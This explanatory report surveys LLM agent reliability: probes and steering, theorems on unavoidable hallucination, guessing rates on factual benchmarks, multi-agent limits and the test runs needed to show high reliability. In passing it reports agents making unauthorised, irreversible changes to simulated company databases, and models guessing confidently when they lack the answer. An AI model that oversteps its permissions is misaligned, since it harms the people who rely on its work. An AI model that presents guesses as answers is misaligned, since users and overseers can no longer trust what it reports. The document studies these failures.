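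The researchers tested three small models on simulated household tasks, shopping, science experiments and navigation. They compared steering against written workflows, which are step-by-step instructions based on past runs. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | No memory | Steering | Written workflows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
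| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

Steering helped every model, but written instructions helped more. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that steering can add something to a good prompt, though a second kind of written advice might have added as much. Unlike written instructions, steering takes up no space in the context window.

The direction has to suit the task. When Zhao and colleagues used a standard method that applies one fixed direction to every task, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 30.6 to 22.8.

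### Arranging the context and the actions

Research on retrieval suggests rules for writing prompts. If irrelevant text competes for the model's attention, a scaffold should remove old pages. If a model retrieves an instruction more easily when something in the current text points to it, the scaffold should repeat the instruction where it applies. A shopping agent that overlooks an instruction to buy only new products might do better if the scaffold put "new only" next to each page of results. These rules are plausible, but the experiments on retrieval heads didn't test them in agents.

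*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) arrived at a similar rule without looking inside the model. The researchers collected moments when an agent received a new request for a step it had already completed, including 248 with the large model Qwen3-235B. They kept the earlier history fixed and changed one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request or where the prompt showed the task state. Qwen3-235B checked whether the step was possible but not whether it was still needed. An accurate checklist of completed steps helped only partly, and an instruction in the latest message that named the step helped most.

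Behavioural methods can also reduce drift from the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a second, 8-billion-parameter language model as a supervisor that intervenes while the agent works. After reinforcement learning, the supervisor raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 5.9 to 15.8 points for agents built on models it hadn't trained with. A probe for drift would need much less computation than a second model, so it could be worth using even if it helped less.

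The format of actions can matter as much as steering. In the earlier web study where agents received correct plans, the share of invalid actions fell from 34% to 2% when agents picked actions from a numbered list instead of writing them out. The numbered list removed a larger share of errors than steering did, without labelled examples or access to activations, though the comparison is rough because the two web studies used different models.

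Ordinary code can catch an invented element, so the experiment by Aghzal and colleagues is more useful as a study of how agents fail than as a model for scaffold design. Probes are more useful for errors that code can't detect.

### Comparing probes with simpler methods

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it improves. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods for changing a model's output with ordinary methods, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and not only with each other. They say successful practical applications are a "relatively small fraction" of the literature, and they cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

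A fair test for an agent would compare the internal method with a behavioural one of equal cost, such as asking the model how confident it is, sampling the action again, or sending the action to an external verifier. If one of these works as well, there is no practical reason to read the activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers, or probes, trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with simpler probes trained directly on a model's activations. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. For an engineer who wants to detect one known kind of error, a simple probe on the activations is therefore a better starting point.

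Asking the model for its confidence is the easiest behavioural method to outperform. In the study by Li and colleagues, one model reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. On AppWorld, a monitor that used only this reported confidence achieved at most about a third of the full monitor's gain.

Token probabilities are a stronger alternative to probes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* tested probes for wrong tool calls in 18 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the probes analysed had AUCs above 0.80. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own output, had an average AUC of 0.62 in models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 in those with 70 billion. The probes' AUC rose by only about 0.06 between the same two groups, so their advantage over perplexity seems to shrink in larger models.

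Resampling may work even better than probing. Healy and colleagues compared their probe with a method that asks the model for the same tool call three times and checks whether the answers agree. Resampling classified 94–95% of calls correctly in all three models they tested, while the probe managed 73–86%. The F1 scores of the two methods are probably not comparable, although the probe's is higher for one model, Qwen-7B (0.77 to 0.62). The probe's recall equals its accuracy for every model, which suggests that its scores average over right and wrong calls, while the resampling scores seem to cover only wrong calls.

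The resampling results imply that only about 11% of Qwen-7B's calls were wrong. If the probe was tested on the same mix of calls, its 74% accuracy is lower than the roughly 89% a detector would get by never flagging an error.

The probe takes less computation than resampling, which triples the number of model calls by drawing three samples for every action. A scaffold could combine the two methods by resampling only when the probe flags an action. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, this would add about 21% to the number of calls instead of 200%, but the scaffold would still miss the 54% of errors that the probe doesn't flag.

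On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li found that a simple adjustment to the scores the model gives its possible actions corrected almost as many of the targeted errors as steering did (37 against 38). Steering turned fewer errors into other errors (14 against 21), but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

### Access, new formats and changing representations

Most companies that build agents on leading models can't use probes, because they reach the model through a service that doesn't expose its activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety concerns about the most powerful models motivate much of interpretability research, but those models are often closed to outside researchers. The models' developers can access the activations, and Anthropic has examined them during a safety audit of Claude. A developer could also return a probe's score with each response, so that customers could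 build scaffolds around it without access to the weights.

Probes also need maintenance. The web agent's probe became much less accurate when the action list changed from JSON to markdown, the kind of edit engineers make routinely. After each edit, someone would have to test the probe again and perhaps collect new labelled examples. A new model needs a new probe, and the method may not work on that model. For example, Li and Li's steering did no better than steering in random directions on two of the seven models they tested.

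A probe can become unreliable during a single run, even if nobody changes the model or the scaffold. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines directions in the activations that correspond to properties such as whether a statement is factual. It finds that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

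An agent's run resembles a long conversation, so a probe trained on early steps may give the scaffold wrong readings at later ones. A probe that works well for ten steps and badly for the next forty can still have a good overall AUC if most of the test examples come from early steps, so engineers should measure its accuracy separately for early and late steps.

The choice of examples used to test a probe also matters. Lampinen and colleagues found that representations of information relevant to the conversation may change, while those of generic information mostly stay the same. At step 50, a probe could still correctly classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true but misclassify a statement about whether the agent has booked a hotel there.

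### Do engineers need an explanation?

Many good scaffold rules come from watching agents fail and trying something else. The team that ran the million-step puzzle noticed that very long responses were often wrong and discarded them. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying an intervention, to measure how many runs it rescues and how many it ruins. Engineers can use either rule, and check directly whether it improves results, without knowing which attention heads are involved.

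The weakness of trial and error is that it doesn't show when a successful rule will stop working. Vasudev and colleagues adjusted their critic's confidence using data from question-answering tasks. On household tasks, this adjustment suppressed useful interventions, and the critic often did better without it. An explanation of why an agent ignores a warning or repeats a step might help engineers predict when a rule will fail. So far, though, the internal methods have had the same weakness, as the change from JSON to markdown showed.

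Orgad and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that some failures, including hallucination, persist as models grow, and that even a partial explanation can rule out hypotheses and guide a design. They cite research on induction heads, which showed what an earlier type of model lacked and influenced the design of a newer architecture called Mamba. They also note that the field is young compared with other sciences, and that its objects of study took their current form only in the past five years.

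So far, trial and error has a better record of improving scaffolds than findings about model internals. Probes are most likely to help with errors that code can't detect and that the model makes every time. Suppose an agent enters a traveller's return date as the departure date. The call has the right format, and if the model misreads the request the same way each time, three samples will agree on the wrong date. In Healy and colleagues' tests, resampling missed more than half of Qwen-7B's wrong calls, presumably because the model repeated its mistakes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* includes plausible but wrong values among the errors its probes learned to detect. The most useful next test would count how many repeated mistakes such a probe catches and how many correct calls it blocks.

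## Do impossibility theorems set a ceiling for agents?

No published theorem sets a ceiling on how reliably an agent can do ordinary work. Several theorems show that every language model must make some errors, but those errors may be too rare to matter. Others set a minimum error rate, but only when the agent lacks information it needs and has to answer anyway. An agent that can look the information up, or say that it doesn't know, can make errors less often than that.

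### Tasks that need more computation than the model performs

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a model can't carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs, so its answer to such a task is a hallucination. To process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a transformer performs on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the tokens mean. In their tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every input of 17 tokens. They count an answer that happens to be right as a hallucination too, so their theorem isn't strictly about how often an agent gets the right result.

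Sikka and Sikka's proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, one task is to run a given program on its own text for n² steps and then give the opposite answer. No program that finishes within n² steps can do this correctly for every program, because when given its own text, it would have to output the opposite of its own answer. A program with enough extra time can do it. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will unavoidably hallucinate on tasks whose running time grows as n³ or faster, where n is the size of the problem in the prompt.

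The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees that some tasks need more operations than a model performs, but it doesn't identify which everyday tasks are among them. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so its length N is at least 2n² tokens. By Sikka and Sikka's own count, the model then performs at least N² operations, or at least 4n⁴, which is more than enough.

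Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a vocabulary of two, which means writing 2^k strings. The model runs again for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the list. The argument's main weakness is that it treats the computation in one pass through the model as the limit for a whole reply. Llama's figure works out to about 6.4 billion operations per token, so a 1,000-token reply would use about 59 times as much computation as reading the 17-token prompt.

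Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens solve the problem. They argue that a single reasoning step may need more computation than the model performs, and that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. They point to tests in which reasoning models failed at larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi. Four months later, Meyerson and colleagues' system completed that puzzle with 20 disks by making a separate, easy model call for each move. The concern about token budgets is still valid for tasks that require exponentially growing amounts of computation, but for those tasks it applies to every computer.

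### What intermediate steps add

A more precise theory explains why a single pass is limited and why writing out intermediate steps helps. A model with 28 layers performs 28 rounds of computation before producing each token, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results on transformers without intermediate steps place them in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of simple voting gates.

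Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model must work out where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit in TC⁰ can follow an arbitrarily long list of such swaps. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analysed how much computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result, a transformer that can write a polynomial number of these tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. With no limit on intermediate tokens,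 a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

The proofs use the text as the machine's memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one place at a time. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction moved. It adds up the earlier moves to find the current position, then retrieves the last symbol written there and computes the next step.

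These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a real model will get every step right. They also assume that the context is as long as the computation and that numerical precision can grow with it if necessary. They therefore remove one supposed ceiling without showing that agents are reliable. Replies of a fixed length are still limited, and researchers have calculated the minimum number of intermediate tokens that various problems require. Cutting off a model's reasoning too early will cause errors that a longer reply could avoid.

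### Can an agent check work it couldn't do?

Sikka and Sikka extend their argument to agents that check other agents' work. They claim that if a task takes more computation than a model can perform, checking the result will generally take too much as well. Their example is a salesperson who has to visit 20 cities by the shortest route. Comparing a proposed route with every alternative would mean examining about 10¹⁷ routes.

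An agent can find the best route without comparing every route. In 1962, Held and Karp published an exact method that builds the best route from the best partial routes. For 20 cities, it takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰ basic steps, or about 420 million. Llama performs more than 200 times as many operations to read 17 tokens. Llama couldn't run this method in one pass, but an agent could write it as a short program that a laptop would finish in seconds.

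For some tasks, checking also takes much less computation than doing the work. To check whether C is the product of n × n matrices A and B, a program can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes on the order of n² steps instead of n³. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such checks.

With enough cities, proving that a route is the shortest becomes impractical by any known method that works for every map. But a delivery company usually needs only a good route, and a program can check a route's length by adding up the distances. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than one, and that researchers are building systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. Their theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on a single short reply, but it doesn't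 limit agents that can run programs.

### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues proved that no computable model can learn every computable function, and this holds however many tokens a model writes. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which constructs a set of right answers to contradict each model in turn. The table shows the idea with three models and three yes-or-no questions.

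| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | no |
| Right answer | no | yes | yes |

The right answer to question 1 is the opposite of model A's answer, the right answer to question 2 is the opposite of model B's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. The construction also works for an infinite list of models if a program can generate the list.

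We could make any single model wrong every time by defining the right answers as the opposite of its outputs, but nobody needs an agent for that task. In ordinary work, such as booking flights or fixing software, the right answers don't depend on what a particular model outputs, so the theorem gives no error rate for that work.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* mentions another proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, that uses a more natural question, whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. But many individual programs are easy to judge, and the proof doesn't establish how often an engineer would meet one that isn't.

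Xu and colleagues' theorem also applies to agents that run programs, because a model combined with a Python interpreter is still a computable system. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and need external aids, such as document retrieval and human intervention. Those aids can make an agent far more accurate. But a model with a finite database is also computable, so there is still some possible set of right answers that its outputs would contradict.

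Abstaining works better. The theorem counts any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know", which isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often errors must occur. In its setting, an opponent picks a language from a known collection and reveals examples from it one at a time, while an algorithm tries to produce new ones. The paper proves that an algorithm can succeed on some collections only if it is allowed a higher error rate. For other collections, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These results apply to abstract collections and an opponent who chooses what to reveal, so they don't show that English or computer code is equally difficult.

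### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives an error rate from the statistics of a model's training text. A model is calibrated in this sense if its probabilities match how often statements occur in the source of that text. Rabanser and colleagues measured something different, the calibration of reported confidence.

Their bound concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. If false versions greatly outnumber true ones, the bound is roughly

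hallucination rate ≥ share of training statements that appear only once − miscalibration

with small corrections that shrink as the training data and the number of plausible falsehoods grow.

Suppose a model's training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate uses the share that appear once, 2,000/10,000 or 20%, as the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from its training text. If it can produce the names but nothing in the text points to the right dates, only about one in 365 of these new statements will be true, so about 19.9% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

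The model could avoid these errors by writing only birthdays it has read, but it would then give zero probability to a fifth of the statements the source will produce. Its miscalibration would be 20 percentage points, and the lower bound on its errors would fall to zero. If only 20 of the 10,000 statements appeared once, the lower bound would be just 0.2%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

The bound applies to a model that writes from memory, with no prompt. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A fact is whatever the source of the documents can contain, so by that definition a model trained on Wikipedia is hallucinating if it produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

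An agent can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday by reasoning longer or running a program, but it can look the date up in a personnel database. How often a fact appeared in training hardly matters if the agent has access to the right records. The bound does describe a real difficulty for agents that have to rely on memory for facts about obscure people, products and legal cases.

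### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends this result and shows that errors arise even if the training data contain none. The proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model rarely generated errors, this classifier would be good at separating true statements from false ones. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, no classifier can do that for cases it hasn't seen.

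They also explain why ordinary training leads to calibration. If raising or lowering all of the model's high probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, training is not finished. A model that has finished this kind of training should therefore be close to calibrated.

But developers don't release models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models before post-training. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of imitating its training data. It's easy to build a system that never hallucinates, such as a table of verified answers that returns "I don't know" for every other question.

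Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because of the way tests score them. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If the test instead deducts c points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point deduction and 90% for a nine-point deduction.

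### How often do current models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Abstaining neither raises nor lowers the score. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, although it leaves out lucky guesses.

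In October 2026, the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra but 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table breaks down the rates for four models, using scores from that article and the test's page. The shares of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.2's guessing rate are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Guessing rate |
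|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Argon's results show that a leading model can avoid most false answers. Ability isn't the main requirement, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a false-answer rate of only 8%. But Argon answers far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the test, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. On these figures, Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

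Changes between model generations also suggest that guessing depends on how developers train their models. In the spring of 2026, The Decoder reported guessing rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, the rate on the earlier set of questions was 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Argon, both Google models, wrong answers fell from about 22% of all questions to 7.5%, while accuracy fell from 55% to 50%.

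The exact rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy. Rates from before and after the revision are therefore hard to compare.

An agent that abstains avoids making a false statement but doesn't complete the task. Suppose a report needs ten facts as hard as those in the test, and the agent's results on them are independent. Working from memory, Fable 5.2 would get all ten right about 9% of the time and include at least one false answer in 72% of its reports. Argon would include a false answer in only 19% of reports, but would get all ten right less than once in 1,000 attempts. Abstention therefore avoids the bound on false statements but doesn't raise the success rate. Raising it requires a way to find the missing facts.

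### Agents that share the same evidence

Adding more agents doesn't supply missing facts either, if they all read the same material. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that no such network can beat one ideal decision-maker who sees all the evidence available to the network. If E is that evidence, A the network's final action, Y the right answer and ℓ the loss from a wrong action, then

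E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(E)

where E[ ] on the left means the average and V(E) is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with the evidence.

The network's messages and random choices depend on the right answer only through the evidence, so the ideal decision-maker could reproduce everything the network does and therefore can't do worse. The result covers planners, workers and critics in any arrangement without loops. It also covers a process that repeats a fixed number of times, because that process can be rewritten without loops.

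Ao and colleagues conclude that a critic that only rereads the existing material can't lower V(E), but an outside test can. In one of their experiments, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered 24.3% of four-option questions about a made-up body of knowledge, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a tool for looking up that knowledge, it correctly answered 82.7%.

They also tested agents that pass information along a chain. On 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% alone, 43.5% in a chain of three agents and 22.5% in a chain of five. The three-agent chain scored 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities for the possible answers. The theorem only rules out a chain that beats the ideal decision-maker. It doesn't predict such large losses, so the low scores mainly show how much these agents' messages left out.

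The comparison with an ideal decision-maker, which has unlimited computing power and never makes mistakes, is also the theorem's main limitation. In the Towers of Hanoi, the rules and the current position determine the right move, so V(E) is zero and the theorem allows perfect reliability. Meyerson and colleagues' use of voting added no new evidence about the puzzle, but it made the system far more reliable because the underlying model was far from ideal. Similarly, running a program on data already in the prompt gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, but it can prevent a real model's arithmetic errors.

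The bound matters when agents already make good use of the information they have. In another experiment, Ao and colleagues gave a planner short reports and asked it to assign resources to service tasks. It got five of eight cases right. A reviewer with only the same reports also got five right, while one with access to the full records got all eight right after an average of 2.25 extra reads. Eight cases is a small sample, but the calculation shows that the planner's choices were already the best possible given the reports, even though they had an average 45.4% chance of error.

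### Five failures that scale may not remove

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines several of these arguments to explain five persistent failures: hallucination, loss of information in long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval, and mismatches between text and images. It derives these failures from undecidability, limited training samples, and finite model capacity.

Undecidability leads to the same kind of guarantee as Xu and colleagues' proof, and limited samples lead to the problem of rare facts. Finite capacity can add a genuine error floor for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a model has to memorise the answers to many yes-or-no questions, half of them yes, and each answer takes one bit of information. If the model can store only a share r of those bits, Claude Shannon's theory of information gives the lowest possible error rate e:

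1 − H(e) = r, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the model can store only half the bits, it must get at least 11% of the answers wrong. If it can store 90%, the minimum is 1.3%. A larger model would have a lower minimum error rate, and a database that holds the answers would remove the minimum entirely.

The case for a ceiling is weaker for the other failures. The paper attributes poor reasoning partly to training that rewards predicting the next token and has no explicit objective for reasoning. But that is only one training method, and developers now also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The paper attributes mismatches between text and images to how models represent the two, which a different design could change.

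The paper argues that information about the target declines as a system retrieves more documents. An ideal reader can't lose information from an extra document, because it can ignore the document, but a real model can get distracted. In Ao and colleagues' experiments, access to Wikipedia lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on the multiple-choice questions from 90.7% to 87.2%. The decline therefore reflects how well the model reads and how well the scaffold selects documents, and engineers can improve both.

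### Which limits apply to real tasks, and to people?

The table shows which of these limits bound the error rate in real work and which also apply to people, whose work others regularly rely on.

| Source of the limit | Does it bound the error rate on real tasks? | Does it apply to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed computation in one reply | Only if the reply is too short and the agent can't run programs | Yes, if they have a fixed time to answer |
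| Right answers that contradict every model | No, it proves only that errors exist | Yes, if a computer could reproduce their answers |
| Rare facts | Yes, for calibrated writing from memory | Yes, if they had to imitate the source in the same way |
| Limited memory | Yes, for facts without a pattern | Yes |
| No new evidence | Yes, when the evidence leaves the answer uncertain | Yes |

People face the same limits and work within them by using records and tools, and by recognizing when information is missing. An accountant looks up last year's invoices in the ledger instead of relying on memory, and uses a spreadsheet for the sums. If a receipt is missing, a careful accountant asks for it or leaves the entry blank. These theorems therefore can't show that agents must remain less reliable than people. People may still be better at noticing what they don't know, but the theorems don't establish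 that, so it has to be measured.

The bounds on frequency also depend on a number that can't be derived from any theorem. To calculate a ceiling for its customer service agent, an airline would have to measure how often a request depends on information that neither the customer nor the airline's records can provide. With such a request, even an ideal agent can only guess or leave it unfinished.

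## What evidence would establish a ceiling, and what would refute one?

One agent that does better than a proposed ceiling is enough to refute it. Establishing a ceiling is much harder, because any failure seen so far could be due to today's models or scaffolds. Four kinds of evidence would help: an error rate that stops falling as computation grows, a failure that persists across very different systems, an internal cause that engineers can't remove without losing something the agent needs, and a theorem that bounds how often a deployed agent fails. Ordinary benchmark scores are poor evidence either way, because most benchmarks are too small to measure rare failures and many contain faulty tasks.

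### The dispute over nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. For an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, three nines means about one failure a day, and five nines means about one every 100 days. In *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy before the unpredictability of their failures stops mattering, and they don't think LLM agents are on track to reach that level.

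METR is more optimistic. Its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

Rabanser and colleagues expect each extra nine of reliability to be about as hard to gain as the one before, and METR's trend implies the same. On METR's curve, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) on a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If β is 1, the odds halve every time the horizon doubles. Cutting them tenfold, which adds about one nine, then takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, agents would go from 50% to 99.9% success on a given task in about 40 months. If β is 0.66, each nine takes about 20 months.

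Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability to remain a barrier unless developers work on it directly, whereas METR expects the existing trend to carry over, so neither is predicting a ceiling. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability in three years, though they don't believe progress is linear. If there were a ceiling, the 50% horizon could keep doubling while the 99.9% horizon stopped growing or never existed.

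### Does the error rate level off?

To look for an error floor, researchers could test a series of agents that differ only in the amount of computation C that goes into training them or running them. They would then fit the curve

error = floor + a·C^(−b)

where a is the part of the error that computation can remove and b sets how fast it goes. The table shows two such curves with invented numbers.

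| Computation (C) | No floor: 10% × C^(−0.3) | Floor of 2%: 2% + 8% × C^(−0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

If the researchers had data only for C between 1 and 8, they couldn't tell whether there was a floor. To reduce the statistical error to half the gap between the curves, they would need about 300,000 runs at C = 2, but usually only about 2,000 at C = 1,000. Testing a wide range of C is therefore far more useful than measuring a narrow range more precisely.

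METR has a similar reason for not fitting its horizons with a curve that levels off. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR also says it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing.

Even a real error floor applies only to what researchers scaled up. In the example based on Stroebl and colleagues' figures, a scaffold with unlimited retries still submitted wrong programs 28% of the time, but stricter tests cut that to 6%. To establish a ceiling on reliability, researchers would have to show that better checks, tools and training don't lower the floor.

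### How many clean runs does each nine take?

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
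| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

The agent also has to be more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would complete 30,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails once in 100,000 would do so 74% of the time. METR's evaluations have about 1,000 runs and usually take at least one or two weeks. Even a perfect score on one of them would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

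These figures assume independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times on tasks in simulated company databases and recorded any unauthorised, irreversible changes they made. In one pooled set of results, about 21% of the variation was between combinations of model and task, and the rest was between repeated runs. If the same were true of a test with 1,000 tasks and 30 runs of each, its 30,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as about 4,200 independent ones. That is enough to demonstrate 99.93% reliability, whereas 30,000 independent runs could demonstrate 99.99%.

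Very short tasks are a good place to look for a ceiling, because a capable agent should almost never fail them. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, METR's curve predicts about 8 failures in 3,000 runs of two-minute tasks, and after the horizon doubles three times, it predicts one. If agents also failed one attempt in 200 at random, as in one of the curves METR tried, the counts would be about 23 and 16. The true slope is uncertain, so the trend over several generations of models would be better evidence than any single count.

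### Faulty tasks can look like a floor

Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys that reject every correct solution, and an agent fails a share e of the sound tasks. If it never passes a faulty task, its measured error is

f + (1 − f)e

As the agent improves, e approaches zero and the measured error levels off at f. On a graph, this looks just like an error floor in the agent.

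*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out. In one task, the answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

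Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults capped scores at roughly 70%. The cap is higher than 52%, presumably because an agent can still pass some of the faulty tasks. In one such task, the answer key accepted only one of several valid orders of steps. The table shows average scores before and after the researchers corrected the tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
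| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first, though some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, since the audit also added missing details to the tasks. Princeton's tracker avoids this problem by removing the faulty tasks instead of rewriting them. The highest accuracy listed in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but the two lists may not cover the same agents.

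Faulty tasks can also hide real errors, because people who know that a benchmark contains mistakes may blame those mistakes for every remaining failure. To check how often this explanation was right, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several models the questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' errors were due to faulty questions or answer keys. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the share was 77%.

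But almost every model made some real mistakes. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o1 made no errors on the 273 corrected SVAMP questions, but by the 3/n rule its true error rate could still have been as high as about 1%. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about benchmarks than about current models.

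Newer benchmarks have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) ran the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and found that they failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Some of those failures may have come from the study's computing environment.

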